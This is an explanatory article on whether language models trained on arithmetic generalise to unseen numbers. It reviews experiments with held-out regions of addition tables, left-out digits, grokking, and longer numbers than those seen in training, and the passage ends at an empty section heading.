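# Do language models generalise to new numbers, or only to familiar concepts? Evidence from training on multi-step procedures

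## What the question asks and what counts as a new number

A language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into them, so their ability with numbers comes from their training text. Researchers have long asked how far that ability extends beyond the examples in the text. The question often comes up because a model gets the product of two large numbers wrong when it has to answer in one go, but right once someone splits the problem into digit products and sums. A common explanation is that the model was "trained on the concept with different numbers".

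The observation holds only for some models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave five small open models bare multiplication prompts and limited their output to ten tokens (short pieces of text, such as part of a word or a few digits), too few to write out any working. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B got every digit right in 26.5% of its answers and Google's Gemma 4 E2B in 2.6%. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, does not always help. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that fine-tuned models still failed on products of two four-digit numbers, and UChicago Data Science puts their accuracy below 1%. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten models on products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits and allowed each up to 32,768 tokens of output. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product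 right. Their success is harder to explain than a failure would be, because it includes numbers that almost certainly never appeared in their training data.

### Two readings of the explanation

The phrase "trained on the concept with different numbers" combines two ideas. The first is that the model's ability came from training on other instances, where an instance is one problem with specific numbers, such as 47 + 48. The second is that if the model has the concept, meaning what all instances of a kind share whatever their numbers, it should get any instance right.

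The origin reading is a weak claim and hard to dispute, since a network that learns from text can only get its arithmetic from that text. The coverage reading is a prediction that experiments can refute, and it can be false even when the origin reading is true. For example, *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small model that solved single-digit problems missing from its training data, such as 5 + 7 and 7 − 5, without error, but failed when the numbers went up to 19.

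Success after splitting also does little to support the coverage reading. For example, Mohsenvand's system works out 74,829 × 6,153 in 56 steps. The problem contains twenty digit products, all in the multiplication table that children learn, so a model that gets the split version right may not have dealt with any new numbers.

Models that fail to multiply in one go may be failing for a reason other than unfamiliar numbers. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* gives the familiar explanation, that a model is less likely to have seen a problem the more complex it gets, but the study it reports on points to storage. Long multiplication produces partial products that the model has to keep until it needs them, and it can't write them down when it gives only the answer. The fine-tuned models had practised exactly this kind of multiplication, so unfamiliar numbers can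 explain at most part of the failure.

### What a model has to work with

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) explains that the basic design of language models has changed little since 2018. A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 250,000. The network, a transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers, mixes information between tokens over many layers, and gives a probability for every possible next token. In training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters to improve the prediction. Both "47 + 48 = 95" and a textbook's explanation of carrying go through this process as ordinary text.

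Tokenisation affects what counts as a new number. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while Gemma 3's takes one digit at a time. When GPT-5 adds 1234567 to a six-digit number, the groups therefore do not line up by place value. GPT-5 was more accurate on long sums when the number of digits was a multiple of three. A number can be new as a whole even if all its tokens are familiar, and the way it is split can still make it harder to work with.

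Token order also matters, but a transformer has no built-in way to represent it. Position encoding adds a signal that marks where each token is in the sequence. If training stops at five-digit numbers, the model is never trained on a digit in the tenth position, even if the digit itself is familiar.

A model also writes from left to right, so when it answers directly, it has to produce the leading digit first, even though that digit can depend on all the digits to its right. For example, 499 + 500 is 999, but 499 + 501 is 1000. Worked steps, which are intermediate results written before the answer, make this easier because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. Researchers call these steps a scratchpad when they train a model on them, and chain of thought when a model reasons in text.

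### Column addition and a count

To add 47 and 48 in columns, we start with the units. There 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 4 + 4 plus the carried 1 is 9, so we write 9 and carry nothing. The answer is 95. This is a procedure, a fixed sequence of steps that solves every instance of a concept. Its unit step, the smallest operation it repeats, is adding two digits and a carry. Its control structure determines which step comes next and how often steps repeat. In column addition, the control structure is to start at the right, move one column left each time, take the carry along, and stop when no digits remain.

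Addition has only 200 possible unit steps, because each combines one of ten digits above, one of ten below and a carry of 0 or 1 (10 × 10 × 2). Mohsenvand's addition table has 242 entries (11 × 11 × 2) because a cell may also be blank, and nine sums with between 4 and 1,024 digits used 202 of them. Longer numbers repeat these steps more often but add hardly any new ones.

The number of possible instances grows quickly with the length of the numbers. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the count by a hundred. For 20-digit numbers, the count is (9 × 10¹⁹)², or about 8 × 10³⁹. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) report in *Nothing from Something* that Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Even if each token were a complete 20-digit sum, with no repeats,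 the text would cover only about one pair in 10²⁷. A model that consistently adds randomly drawn pairs of this size correctly therefore cannot be relying on memorised answers. The same count applies to products, so the perfect scores in Mohsenvand's comparison also rule out a table of answers.

The argument does not hold for short numbers. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched the public post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 for test sums and found 76 of the 98 two-digit sums, one four-digit sum and no six-digit sums. A model could therefore have memorised most of the two-digit test.

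GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has been described both as computing sums and as recalling examples. Its developers reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that they had searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit test sums and found 17, though the search covered only two ways of writing a sum and may have missed some. They also noticed that wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, and concluded that the model was attempting the computation. A year later, *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reported that GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, a showpiece sum that comes to 99999999. When the last digit of the second number was removed, GPT-3 still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. The paper's guess was that the model was recalling examples. The two accounts may both be correct, each for a different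 range of numbers.

The counting argument cannot rule out a mixture of methods. A network might estimate the rough size of an answer in one way, work out its last digits in another, and have memorised a few well-known sums. Bolton and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3.5-2B. Its wrong products were off by 1.1% on average, and when the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Whatever produces these answers works on numbers the model has never seen, but it is not a complete multiplication procedure.

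Training experiments on small models have the same limit. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained a small network to add numbers of up to three digits perfectly from about 2,500 examples, provided the answer's digits were written in reverse order. Those examples cover only 0.25% of the million possible pairs, so memorised answers can't explain the result. But 2,500 sums also include each of the 200 unit steps (two digits plus a carry of 0 or 1) about a dozen times on average in the tens column, and as often in the hundreds. The network could have learned the steps separately for each column, which would leave it unable to handle a fourth.

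Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, trace the difficulty to the philosopher Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 could have been following either rule. No finite list of correct sums can rule out every rule of this kind, and Mohsenvand proves a similar result for models that can read their own earlier steps. Tests can make the remaining patchwork rules less and less plausible, and how well they do this depends a good deal on how far the test numbers are from the training numbers.

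### How new is a new number?

A model may have learned one of three things. It may have learned instances, which are stored answers that it can adjust for close neighbours. It may have learned unit steps, which it performs reliably in the arrangements that occurred in training, but no control structure that works beyond them. Or it may have learned the whole procedure, including the control structure. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses two categories. It classes reasoning as rule-based if the required "unit rules" are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can cover them, and as case-based otherwise. Unit steps need a separate category because a model can learn all 200 and still combine them incorrectly in a long sum.

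The table lists kinds of novelty roughly in order of their distance from training, with the result to expect in each case.

| What is new | Example | If the model has instances | If it has unit steps | If it has the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pair among seen neighbours | 47 + 48 is missing, 46 + 48 and 47 + 49 are not | Success | Success | Success |
| A held-out region | No pair with both numbers from 40 to 60 | Failure away from the edges | Success where training contains every step needed | The same as for unit steps |
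| A digit | No 7 in any problem | Answers that would suit 6 or 8 | Failure | Failure, unless other examples fix the digit's value |
| A longer number | Training up to 5 digits, test on 10 | Failure | Failure or steep decline | Success |
| More steps | Training on up to four numbers to add, test on eight | Failure | Failure or steep decline | Success |
| A combination of steps | Sums and products taught apart, test on (12 + 7) × 5 | Failure | Parts right, whole often wrong | Success if the control structure extends to joining the parts |
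| A concept | Addition taught, test on subtraction | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Most ordinary tests fall in the top row. In a random split, the experimenter draws the test problems at random from the same pool as the training problems. Hu and colleagues did this with the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, putting 70% into training. A sum like 47 + 48 has eight immediate neighbours (other pairs in which each number differs by at most one), and the chance that all eight are missing from training is about 1 in 15,000. A model that adjusts the nearest stored sum will do as well on such a test as one that adds by columns, so a perfect score doesn't show which method the model uses.

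To create a held-out region, the experimenter removes a whole block of problems from the training data and tests the model on problems inside it. Hu and colleagues removed every sum in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. These 441 sums are under 5% of the total, so a shortage of training data cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The closest sum to 47 + 48 that remains in the training data is 39 + 48, eight away.

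Holding out a block of sums can also remove individual steps from the training set. In this case, a model trained on worked steps failed on 47 + 48 because no remaining sum had 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Failure on held-out sums is evidence that a model learned specific instances only if every step those sums need still appears somewhere in the training set.

Length generalisation means solving problems with more digits, operands or steps than any in training. Barman and colleagues observe that extra digits change the size of the input but not the rule, which makes length the most direct test of a procedure. But a longer number is new in several ways at once. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests these separately in models trained on strings like 49+07=056. One test keeps the values below 100 but writes them in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056.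 Another uses three-digit numbers without a carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, and a third adds that carry, as in 289 + 173. If a model already fails on the padded version, it has trouble with the layout, so its failure on longer sums is poor evidence about how well it has learned addition.

An unseen digit is harder to interpret. People could not add with a numeral whose value they had never learned, so a model's failure to do so is not evidence that it lacks a procedure. Zeng and colleagues left out each digit from 0 to 9 in turn but kept it as the last digit of two-digit answers, which gives a model some evidence of what it stands for. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced digits with unfamiliar symbols, such as Y for 7, without changing the arithmetic. Twelve leading models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary sums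 with numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits, but did badly on the same task in the new symbols. Either a procedure tied to the familiar numerals or a patchwork would produce that result.

Zero is a special case because it is a missing digit and arguably also a missing concept. A model trained only to add and subtract the digits 1 to 9 has seen no example of a number that leaves others unchanged. Failure on 3 + 0 would therefore be consistent with all three accounts of what the model has learned, and none of them would be enough to explain success.

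## Training with some numbers left out

When a held-out region lies in the middle of the trained range, a model's failure there can't come from longer inputs or untrained positions in the sequence. The best-known experiments of this kind are from Hu and colleagues (2024). Their models are several generations old, but later work still builds on the design.

### Squares cut out of the addition table

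Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, on five tasks. The first two were adding numbers from 0 to 99, in base 10 and in base 9. The third, modular addition, used numbers from 0 to 112 and asked for the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The fourth, called linear regression, asked for the value of a + 2b + 3. The fifth was a traditional school puzzle that asks how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm, given the number of heads and legs.

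When problems were split at random between training and testing, the models got every test problem right. When training left out a square of problems with sides of 20 (in ordinary addition, those with both numbers from 40 to 60), GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the square but mostly failed further in. The failures form a dark "hole" when accuracy is plotted with one number on each axis.

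Several checks make it unlikely that the hole is an accident of the set-up. Every token in the test problems also occurred in training. Leaving out squares in three random places, with sides between 20 and 40, produced holes too. The hole remained after repeating the rarer numbers until all were equally common. It also remained when GPT-2 was trained from scratch on base-9 sums, although that model scored above 98% on a random split. The hole appeared after about four passes through the training data and was still there after 100.

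Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the square. With sides of 10, the hole vanished and GPT-2 scored 100%. Accuracy fell as the sides grew to 20, 30 and 40. GPT-2-medium, which has nearly three times as many parameters, did better on the larger squares but slightly worse on the smallest. More data didn't help when the square grew in proportion. Holes remained with numbers up to 199 and sides of 40, and with numbers up to 499 and sides of 100.

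### Worked steps turn the hole into triangles

Hu and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with a scratchpad, in which the model wrote out each column, including the carry, before it gave the answer. Accuracy on squares with sides of 20 or more rose sharply. The remaining failures now formed triangles, each with its long side along the line where a column starts to produce a carry.

The triangles appear because leaving out the square removes some steps from the training data. One is 4 + 4 + 1, whose absence makes 47 + 48 fail. It can't occur in the units column either, because that column never receives a carry. The steps 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1 are missing for the same reason, and the absence of 5 + 5 + 1 makes 57 + 58 fail. Of the 441 sums in the square, 180 need one of these four steps.

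The model could add 42 and 43, which requires 4 + 4 in the tens column without a carry. No training sum contained that step in the tens column, but many contained it in the units column, such as 14 + 24. With the working written out, the model could therefore apply a step learned in one column to another. But it could not get 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4, so it had not learned that an incoming carry raises the result by one.

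Hu and colleagues conclude that even a scratchpad does not teach models to reason by rules, because the models only repeat steps they have seen. This is harsh by their own definition of rule-based reasoning, which allows for a finite set of memorised steps. The training set lacked four of the 200 unit steps. A model that fails only on sums that need one of those four has learned the other unit steps. Two-digit sums can hardly test whether it has also learned the control structure.

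Missing steps don't account for every error. Leaving out the square with sides of 10, which runs from 45 to 55, removes none of the 200 steps from training. For example, 44 + 46 still contains 4 + 4 + 1. Yet the models with worked steps did worse on that square than the models that answered directly.

### Does a hole show case-based reasoning?

Hu and colleagues use "case-based" to describe behaviour. They call a model's reasoning case-based if its accuracy on certain problems collapses when certain training examples are removed, and they say explicitly that they don't mean a program that looks up stored cases. A hole in accuracy is therefore enough to count as case-based reasoning, but it doesn't show what the network has learned instead of addition.

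One candidate is column addition with a separate set of steps for each column. A network that had learned this would fail on 47 + 48 if it had never seen two 4s in the tens place, however many nearby sums it had seen. Any 21 consecutive numbers include a complete run such as 50 to 59, so every square with sides of 20 or more removes at least one pair of tens digits from the training data entirely. The square with sides of 10 removes none, and it is the one on which GPT-2 scored 100%. Both accounts therefore predict that the hole disappears for this square.

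The errors of a larger model fit the column account better. Hu and colleagues took the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B and trained it from scratch on base-9 sums of numbers up to 699. They left out a square of number pairs with sides of 140. The model usually failed when both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds place, the only pair of hundreds digits that the square removes completely. For 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, it gave 501, 502 and 503. The correct answers in base 9 are 801, 802 and 803, so the model went wrong only in adding the hundreds digits, the step for which it had no training examples.

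A much older experiment suggests the same. In *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on pictures of sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, with the total as the label. They removed whole numbers from the training set, which is more drastic than removing a square because those numbers then appear in no training sum. Leaving out a single number did no harm. Leaving out 33 to 37 and 62 to 68 caused a few errors on sums where both numbers had been left out, and most of those answers were exactly 10 too low. For example, the network gave 121 for 66 + 65 instead of 131. When 60 to 69 were left out, accuracy collapsed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the digit 6 never appearing in the tens place during training.

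The 2023 experiments with the small network that learned three-digit addition from reversed answers included similar tests. The researchers picked 100, 200 or 500 numbers at random and removed every sum containing any of them from the training data. Even with half of all numbers missing, the network that wrote its answers in reverse added the missing numbers with almost no errors. When a number such as 537 is left out, other numbers in the training data still have a 5 in the hundreds, a 3 in the tens or a 7 in the units. The result rules out the idea that the network memorised each number as a unit, and is what a network that adds column by column would produce.

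When the researchers removed the digit 5 from a single column, the same network got 66% of sums with a 5 in the units right, 94% with a 5 in the tens and 85% with a 5 in the hundreds. The network would have made far more errors if it had learned separate steps for each column, so it must have carried over some of what it had learned about 5 from the other columns.

Missing column steps can't explain every hole either. With numbers up to 199, leaving out a square in the middle of the range would still leave every column step in the training data (180 + 85 still has two 8s in the tens), yet Hu and colleagues report a hole there too. The randomly placed squares are also hard to reconcile with any claim that the network understood addition. Most of these squares lie off the diagonal, so when 30 + 70 is missing, 70 + 30 is still in the training data. GPT-2 apparently did not use the fact that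 the two are equal.

### Could the training data support another rule?

A network might also have learned a smooth rule that fits all the training sums and goes wrong only in the gap. If the network treated numbers as quantities, such a rule should do well there. The training set includes 39 + 48 = 87 and 61 + 48 = 109, and a straight line between them gives exactly 95 for 47 + 48. A smooth rule that was off by one would still count as a complete failure, because on the accuracy maps 94 and 12 are equally wrong answers to 47 + 48. A network could therefore have a hole in its map and still estimate the size of the answer well.

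A learner can work out the left-out sums from the training data if it assumes that each answer is the sum of two amounts, one that depends only on the first number and one that depends only on the second. For 47 + 48, it can add 47 + 10 = 57 and 10 + 48 = 58, then subtract 10 + 10 = 20 to get 95. Without some assumption of this kind, the data don't determine the answer, because they also perfectly fit a version of Kripke's quus that returns 5 inside the left-out square and the ordinary sum everywhere else.

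A network's behaviour in the gap therefore depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules over others when several fit the data. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the experiment on modular addition and on a + 2b + 3 with two pretrained models of 1.1 billion parameters. One was OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer. The other, FANformer-1B, had sine and cosine functions built into its attention layers, where a transformer mixes information between tokens. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training problems. In the middle of the square, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to almost zero, while FANformer-1B showed no obvious hole.

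Dong and colleagues conclude that their model has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. A narrower reading is that waves suit these two tasks, because modular addition goes round in a circle and the last digit of a + 2b + 3 repeats as a or b increases. The comparison does show that the hole depends on the learner as well as the data, since the same problems were missing for both models. Barman and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply to scepticism about rule learning, and object that giving a network the right bias for one task doesn't show that it can learn new rules in general.

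Transformers can work out a missing case even when all the most similar cases suggest the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a small transformer on a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every time step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and the network never received the correct output for one of them. Changing any one cell in that pattern reverses the answer, so methods that rely on the most similar training cases were wrong every time.

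The transformer recovered the missing output in 8 of 80 runs. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. Recovery was possible because the transformer had to predict four time steps in a row, so a wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused errors in later predictions that counted in training. On a related rule, none of ten runs succeeded when the network predicted only one step.

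The squares lack this indirect evidence, since no training problem there depends on the value of 47 + 48. Ordinary text may well contain problems that do, such as 47 + 48 + 5 = 100, which would give a model evidence about the missing sum. Gray's result shows that transformers can use this kind of evidence, but it doesn't show how often large language models do so.

### The squares in larger pretrained models

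Pretraining weakens the drop in accuracy on left-out numbers. When Hu and colleagues trained a model with the Llama-2-7B architecture from scratch on base-9 sums of numbers up to 99, it scored 30.2% inside the left-out square, compared with 92% on a random split. When they fine-tuned the pretrained version instead, its errors lay along diagonal bands that crossed both the square and the training region, and were not clearly concentrated in the square.

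They suggest that Llama may have met base-9 sums before, or that pretraining had given it tendencies that happen to suit the task. To test this, they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The arithmetic was the same and training accuracy was again close to 100%, but accuracy now dropped on the numbers left out of training. Llama's earlier success therefore depended on the familiar digits. As with Yan and colleagues' test using unfamiliar symbols, this doesn't rule out a procedure tied to those digits.

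The strongest model Hu and colleagues tested was GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. They used base-9 sums of numbers up to 699 and left a 300-by-300 square of problems, 18.5% of the total, out of the training data. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 got 97.5% of the sums in the square right, compared with almost 100% on a random split. Hu and colleagues regard this gap as small, but still as further evidence of case-based reasoning. However, the middle of the square is 150 away from the nearest training problem, and leaving out the square removes every problem with any of nine pairs of hundreds digits. A model that mainly adapted answers from nearby training problems could not have scored 97.5%.

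Without fine-tuning, a later version of GPT-3.5 got only 8.8% of three-digit base-9 sums right, so the fine-tuned model was not simply repeating a skill it could already use on request. The most natural explanation is that fine-tuning adapted what the model had learned about ordinary addition. If so, "trained on the concept with different numbers" describes this case fairly well.

Close examples did matter when GPT-3.5 had to learn from its prompt. Hu and colleagues gave it ten worked base-9 sums before each question, five of them random and five that differed from the question by a single digit. They then removed every combination of examples within each group. In all 14 tests, the similar sums contributed more to the correct answer than the random ones. They chose these 14 because the examples improved accuracy by more than 80%, so the result applies to problems the model could solve only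 with help.

### Leaving out a digit

Removing a digit from every problem goes further than removing a square, because the model then has no practice with that digit. Zeng and colleagues first removed zero. They generated 10,000 problems that add and subtract two to four single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, and excluded every problem containing a zero, except where the zero was the last digit of an answer such as 10 or 20.

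None of Zeng and colleagues' models learned to handle zero. These included a transformer with 800,000 parameters and three versions of a model the size of GPT-2, two of them pretrained on text. Training accuracy levelled off, but accuracy on problems with zero never improved. Two open models with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, failed as well. For these two, the researchers replaced the digits and signs with new symbols so that the models could not draw directly on what they had read about 0.

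When just 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, a pretrained model got more than 60% of the test problems right. With 1,024 such problems, it got more than 90% right. On average, pretraining reduced the number of these examples needed to reach the same accuracy by 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%).

The pretraining text contained no arithmetic, and the researchers removed most numerals from it. But they converted many of these into words, such as "100%" into "one hundred percent". The benefit may therefore come more from reading about quantities, and perhaps from words like "nothing", than from language in general.

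When Zeng and colleagues left out each digit in turn, 4, 5 and 6 were easiest for the models and 0, 1 and 9 were hardest. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0, 1 and 7. Difficulty seems to depend on how close a digit is to either end of the range, since 7 is the top digit in base 8 but not in base 10. These results don't fully support the paper's stated finding that zero is a special case and that models have no trouble with other digits.

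When the network made errors on problems containing a digit it had never practised, it usually treated that digit as a different one. In one run trained without the digit 7, 89% of the errors on problems containing a 7 were the answers that would have been correct if the 7 had been a 6. Without 5, the network treated 5 as 6 in 80% of its errors. Digits at the ends of the range have a neighbour on only one side, and their substitutes were further off. The network mostly treated 9 as 6 or 5, and 0 as 4 or 5.

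The errors suggest that the network placed a missing digit among the digits it had learned and calculated with the nearest learned value, or with a mid-range value if it had little information about the digit. The rest of the calculation was often correct. This amounts to a smooth estimate of the missing digit's value, which the training data left largely undetermined.

### Generalisation that comes late

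Some networks first memorise their training problems and much later begin to solve new ones. Researchers call this grokking. If they test such a network too early, they could wrongly conclude that it only memorises.

The usual demonstration is modular addition, with training on a small random sample of the possible number pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, uses addition modulo 97 and trains networks on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs. The sample has to be small because networks trained on more pairs generalise without the delay. Training also includes weight decay, which pushes the network's parameters towards zero. One explanation is that memorising more examples requires larger parameters, while the size a rule requires stays the same, so weight decay favours the rule once the training set is large enough.

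Earlier studies of the internals of such networks reported that they represent numbers as angles and add the angles, which seems to be a real rule. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated one of these studies, on addition modulo 59, but left out a square with sides of 16 instead of splitting the data at random. They trained five networks for 20,000 passes through the data. Accuracy on the square rose after the networks memorised the training pairs, as in grokking, but holes remained in all five. This is stronger evidence of dependence on nearby cases than the GPT-2 experiments provide, because each number is a single token and there are no columns from which a step could be missing.

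So the arrangement of the training pairs can matter more than their number. Removing the square left about 92% of the pairs in training, but the networks still failed on the pairs inside it. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a different network also worked with 59 × 59 addition pairs, and it needed only about a quarter of them, drawn from the whole table, to generalise to the rest. It could also answer b + 14 after training on 14 + b, where b stood for a number given earlier in the sequence.

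Random splits also make the test easier because a test pair's mirror image, the same two numbers in reverse order, can be in the training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that in addition modulo 61, with a third of the pairs in training, this was true of about 800 of the 2,494 test pairs. A network could get those right by ignoring the order of the two numbers. The squares that Hu and colleagues placed in the middle of the table remove both versions of each sum from training.

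In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained networks to find a given digit of a number below 1,000 when it is written in a base from 2 to 30. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on pairs of number and base that were left out of training. The researchers note that the networks can't have memorised these pairs, but that the result doesn't prove their method would work beyond the trained range.

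### How many numbers are enough

A network that learns a procedure should need only enough examples to cover the steps. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) measured how many different numbers a transformer has to see. The task is one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The network reads the digits of a number up to 200,000 and writes the digits of the result, leading digit first. The threshold is the number of training integers the network needs to get 90% of unseen integers completely right within 30,000 training steps.

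The delay between memorising and generalising appeared only below this threshold. In bases 6 and 8, every network fitted its training set within the first 1,500 steps, and those trained on enough different integers generalised at about the same time. In an earlier set of base-8 runs, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 5,000 integers cut the time needed to reach 90% accuracy from 30,000 steps to 4,000.

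The threshold depended heavily on the base. For each base, the table gives the average threshold over two runs and the number of possible unit steps in 3n + 1 (each digit combined with an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2).

| Base | Possible unit steps | Digits that let an incoming carry affect the outgoing one | Integers needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | None | 410 |
| 12 | 36 | None | 1,700 |
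| 24 | 72 | None | 2,030 |
| 16 | 48 | 2 of 16 | 5,460 |
| 8 | 24 | 2 of 8 | 6,230 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 of 2 | 7,330 |

In base 6, about 400 integers, or one in every 500, were enough. The nearest training number was typically hundreds away from the test number, so the model could not have succeeded by adjusting the answer for a number close in size. The number of unit steps doesn't explain how many integers each base needed, since base 2 has only six steps and needed the most.

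Gomezjurado Gonzalez explains the order by how far a carry can travel. In base 6, tripling the digit 5 gives 15. Adding an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2 gives 15, 16 or 17, and the outgoing carry is 2 in each case. The network can therefore work out each digit of the result from a few neighbouring digits. In base 8, an incoming carry of 1 turns 15 into 16 and changes the outgoing carry from 1 to 2. A change in the last digit can therefore travel through a row of such digits to the front of the number, where the network has to start writing.

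She had written down this prediction before training, along with the rival prediction that bases with shorter inputs would be easier. The carry explanation fit the results better in all three planned comparisons. It also correctly predicted what happened when 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1. Bases 10 and 20 became the easy ones, with thresholds of about 470 and 1,990, while the threshold for base 6 rose to about 10,000. The carry explanation doesn't account for why base 6 needed far fewer integers than bases 12 and 24, although Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that the threshold in this group rises with the number of digit symbols.

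Just below the threshold, the networks in bases 8 and 16 made more errors the longer the row of digits that could pass a carry along. They had evidently learned most of the steps, but not how to follow them across long rows. Decimal addition has the same difficulty wherever two digits add up to 9, because that column passes on any carry it receives. Only about one in a hundred random three-digit sums has such a column in both the tens and the hundreds place, so a model that failed on all of those sums could still score close to 99%.

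## Training on short numbers and testing on longer ones

A network trained on all 200 unit steps can still fail on a longer number, because it must locate the digits that belong together in positions it never had to use during training.

### The same steps in new places

If each character in 358+467=825 is one token, the first number is in positions 1 to 3, the plus sign in 4, the second number in 5 to 7, the equals sign in 8 and the answer in 9 to 11. To write the first digit of the answer, the model needs the hundreds digits in positions 1 and 5, which are eight and four positions back.

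In 241358 + 130467 = 371825, the last three columns are the same as before, and the other three (1 + 0, 4 + 3 and 2 + 1) involve no carry, so every unit step is easy. But the answer now starts at position 15, and the digits to add for its first digit are fourteen and seven places back. A model trained only on three-digit sums could have learned to look eight and four places back, which always worked in training. Here it would land on the plus sign and a 4 from the middle of the second number. The model also never saw positions 13 to 20 in training, since a three-digit sum takes up at most 12 tokens.

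Writing the leading digit first adds to the difficulty. If the model writes 371825 backwards, as 528173, it starts with 8 + 7, and each later digit depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column before. The digits already written show what that carry was. In a column with 5 and 4, for example, a 9 means that no carry came in or went out, while a 0 means that one came in and one went out. Carries then move in the direction the model writes, as *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) points out.

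Many experiments also reverse the two given numbers, so that the sum becomes 853142 + 764031 = 528173. The first digit of each number is then always the units digit and the second the tens digit, whatever the number's length. But matching digits are still seven places apart instead of four, so reversal helps with carrying but doesn't solve alignment.

### From five digits to fifteen

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 20 digits. The networks predicted all the digits of the answer at once, so the order of writing them could not affect the results. All the networks reached 100% exact-match accuracy (the share of answers with every digit right) on five-digit numbers.

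Accuracy on longer numbers depended on the position encoding. Absolute encodings represent each token's position counted from the start of the sequence, and the best network that used them got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. Relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens. The best network that used these got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right, although no network in the same comparison got above 21.3% on 20 digits.

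Jelassi and colleagues explain that a network with absolute positions has to learn the rules of addition separately for each position. Their training curves support this. Networks with absolute positions learned each digit of the answer independently, whereas those with relative positions learned all the middle digits at the same time, as we would expect from a single method for every column. Carrying was not the main obstacle, because networks with absolute positions still failed on longer numbers when the task was addition without carrying, in which 99 and 35 give 24. The digits they got right were almost always the five leftmost, which were in positions they had trained on.

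Relative position encodings were also unreliable. On 15-digit sums, a standard transformer averaged 97.2% accuracy, but a larger version with the same encoding averaged only 47.3%. Another network got 57% of 20-digit sums right, and nearly all its errors were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row.

Multiplication was harder. After training on products of five-digit and three-digit numbers, no network, whatever its position encoding, could multiply a six-digit number by a three-digit one. The researchers then included 50 products of a 35-digit and a three-digit number in a training set of 5,000. This method, which they call train-set priming, raised accuracy to nearly 100% on both lengths. It didn't work with fewer than 25 long examples. Fine-tuning on long products after the main training took about 1,000 examples, and the network lost its ability to multiply five-digit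 numbers.

Fifty examples are too few for memorised answers to explain this result, so the network must have reused what it had learned from shorter products. But priming helped only at the lengths in the examples. Priming with 35-digit numbers helped only with 35 digits, and after priming with even lengths the network still couldn't handle odd ones. A network that can multiply numbers of 32 and 34 digits but not 33 hasn't learned a control structure that repeats a step until the digits run out. The researchers needed 500 long examples, spread across all lengths from 6 to 35, to get over 95% accuracy at every length.

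### Same data, different outcomes

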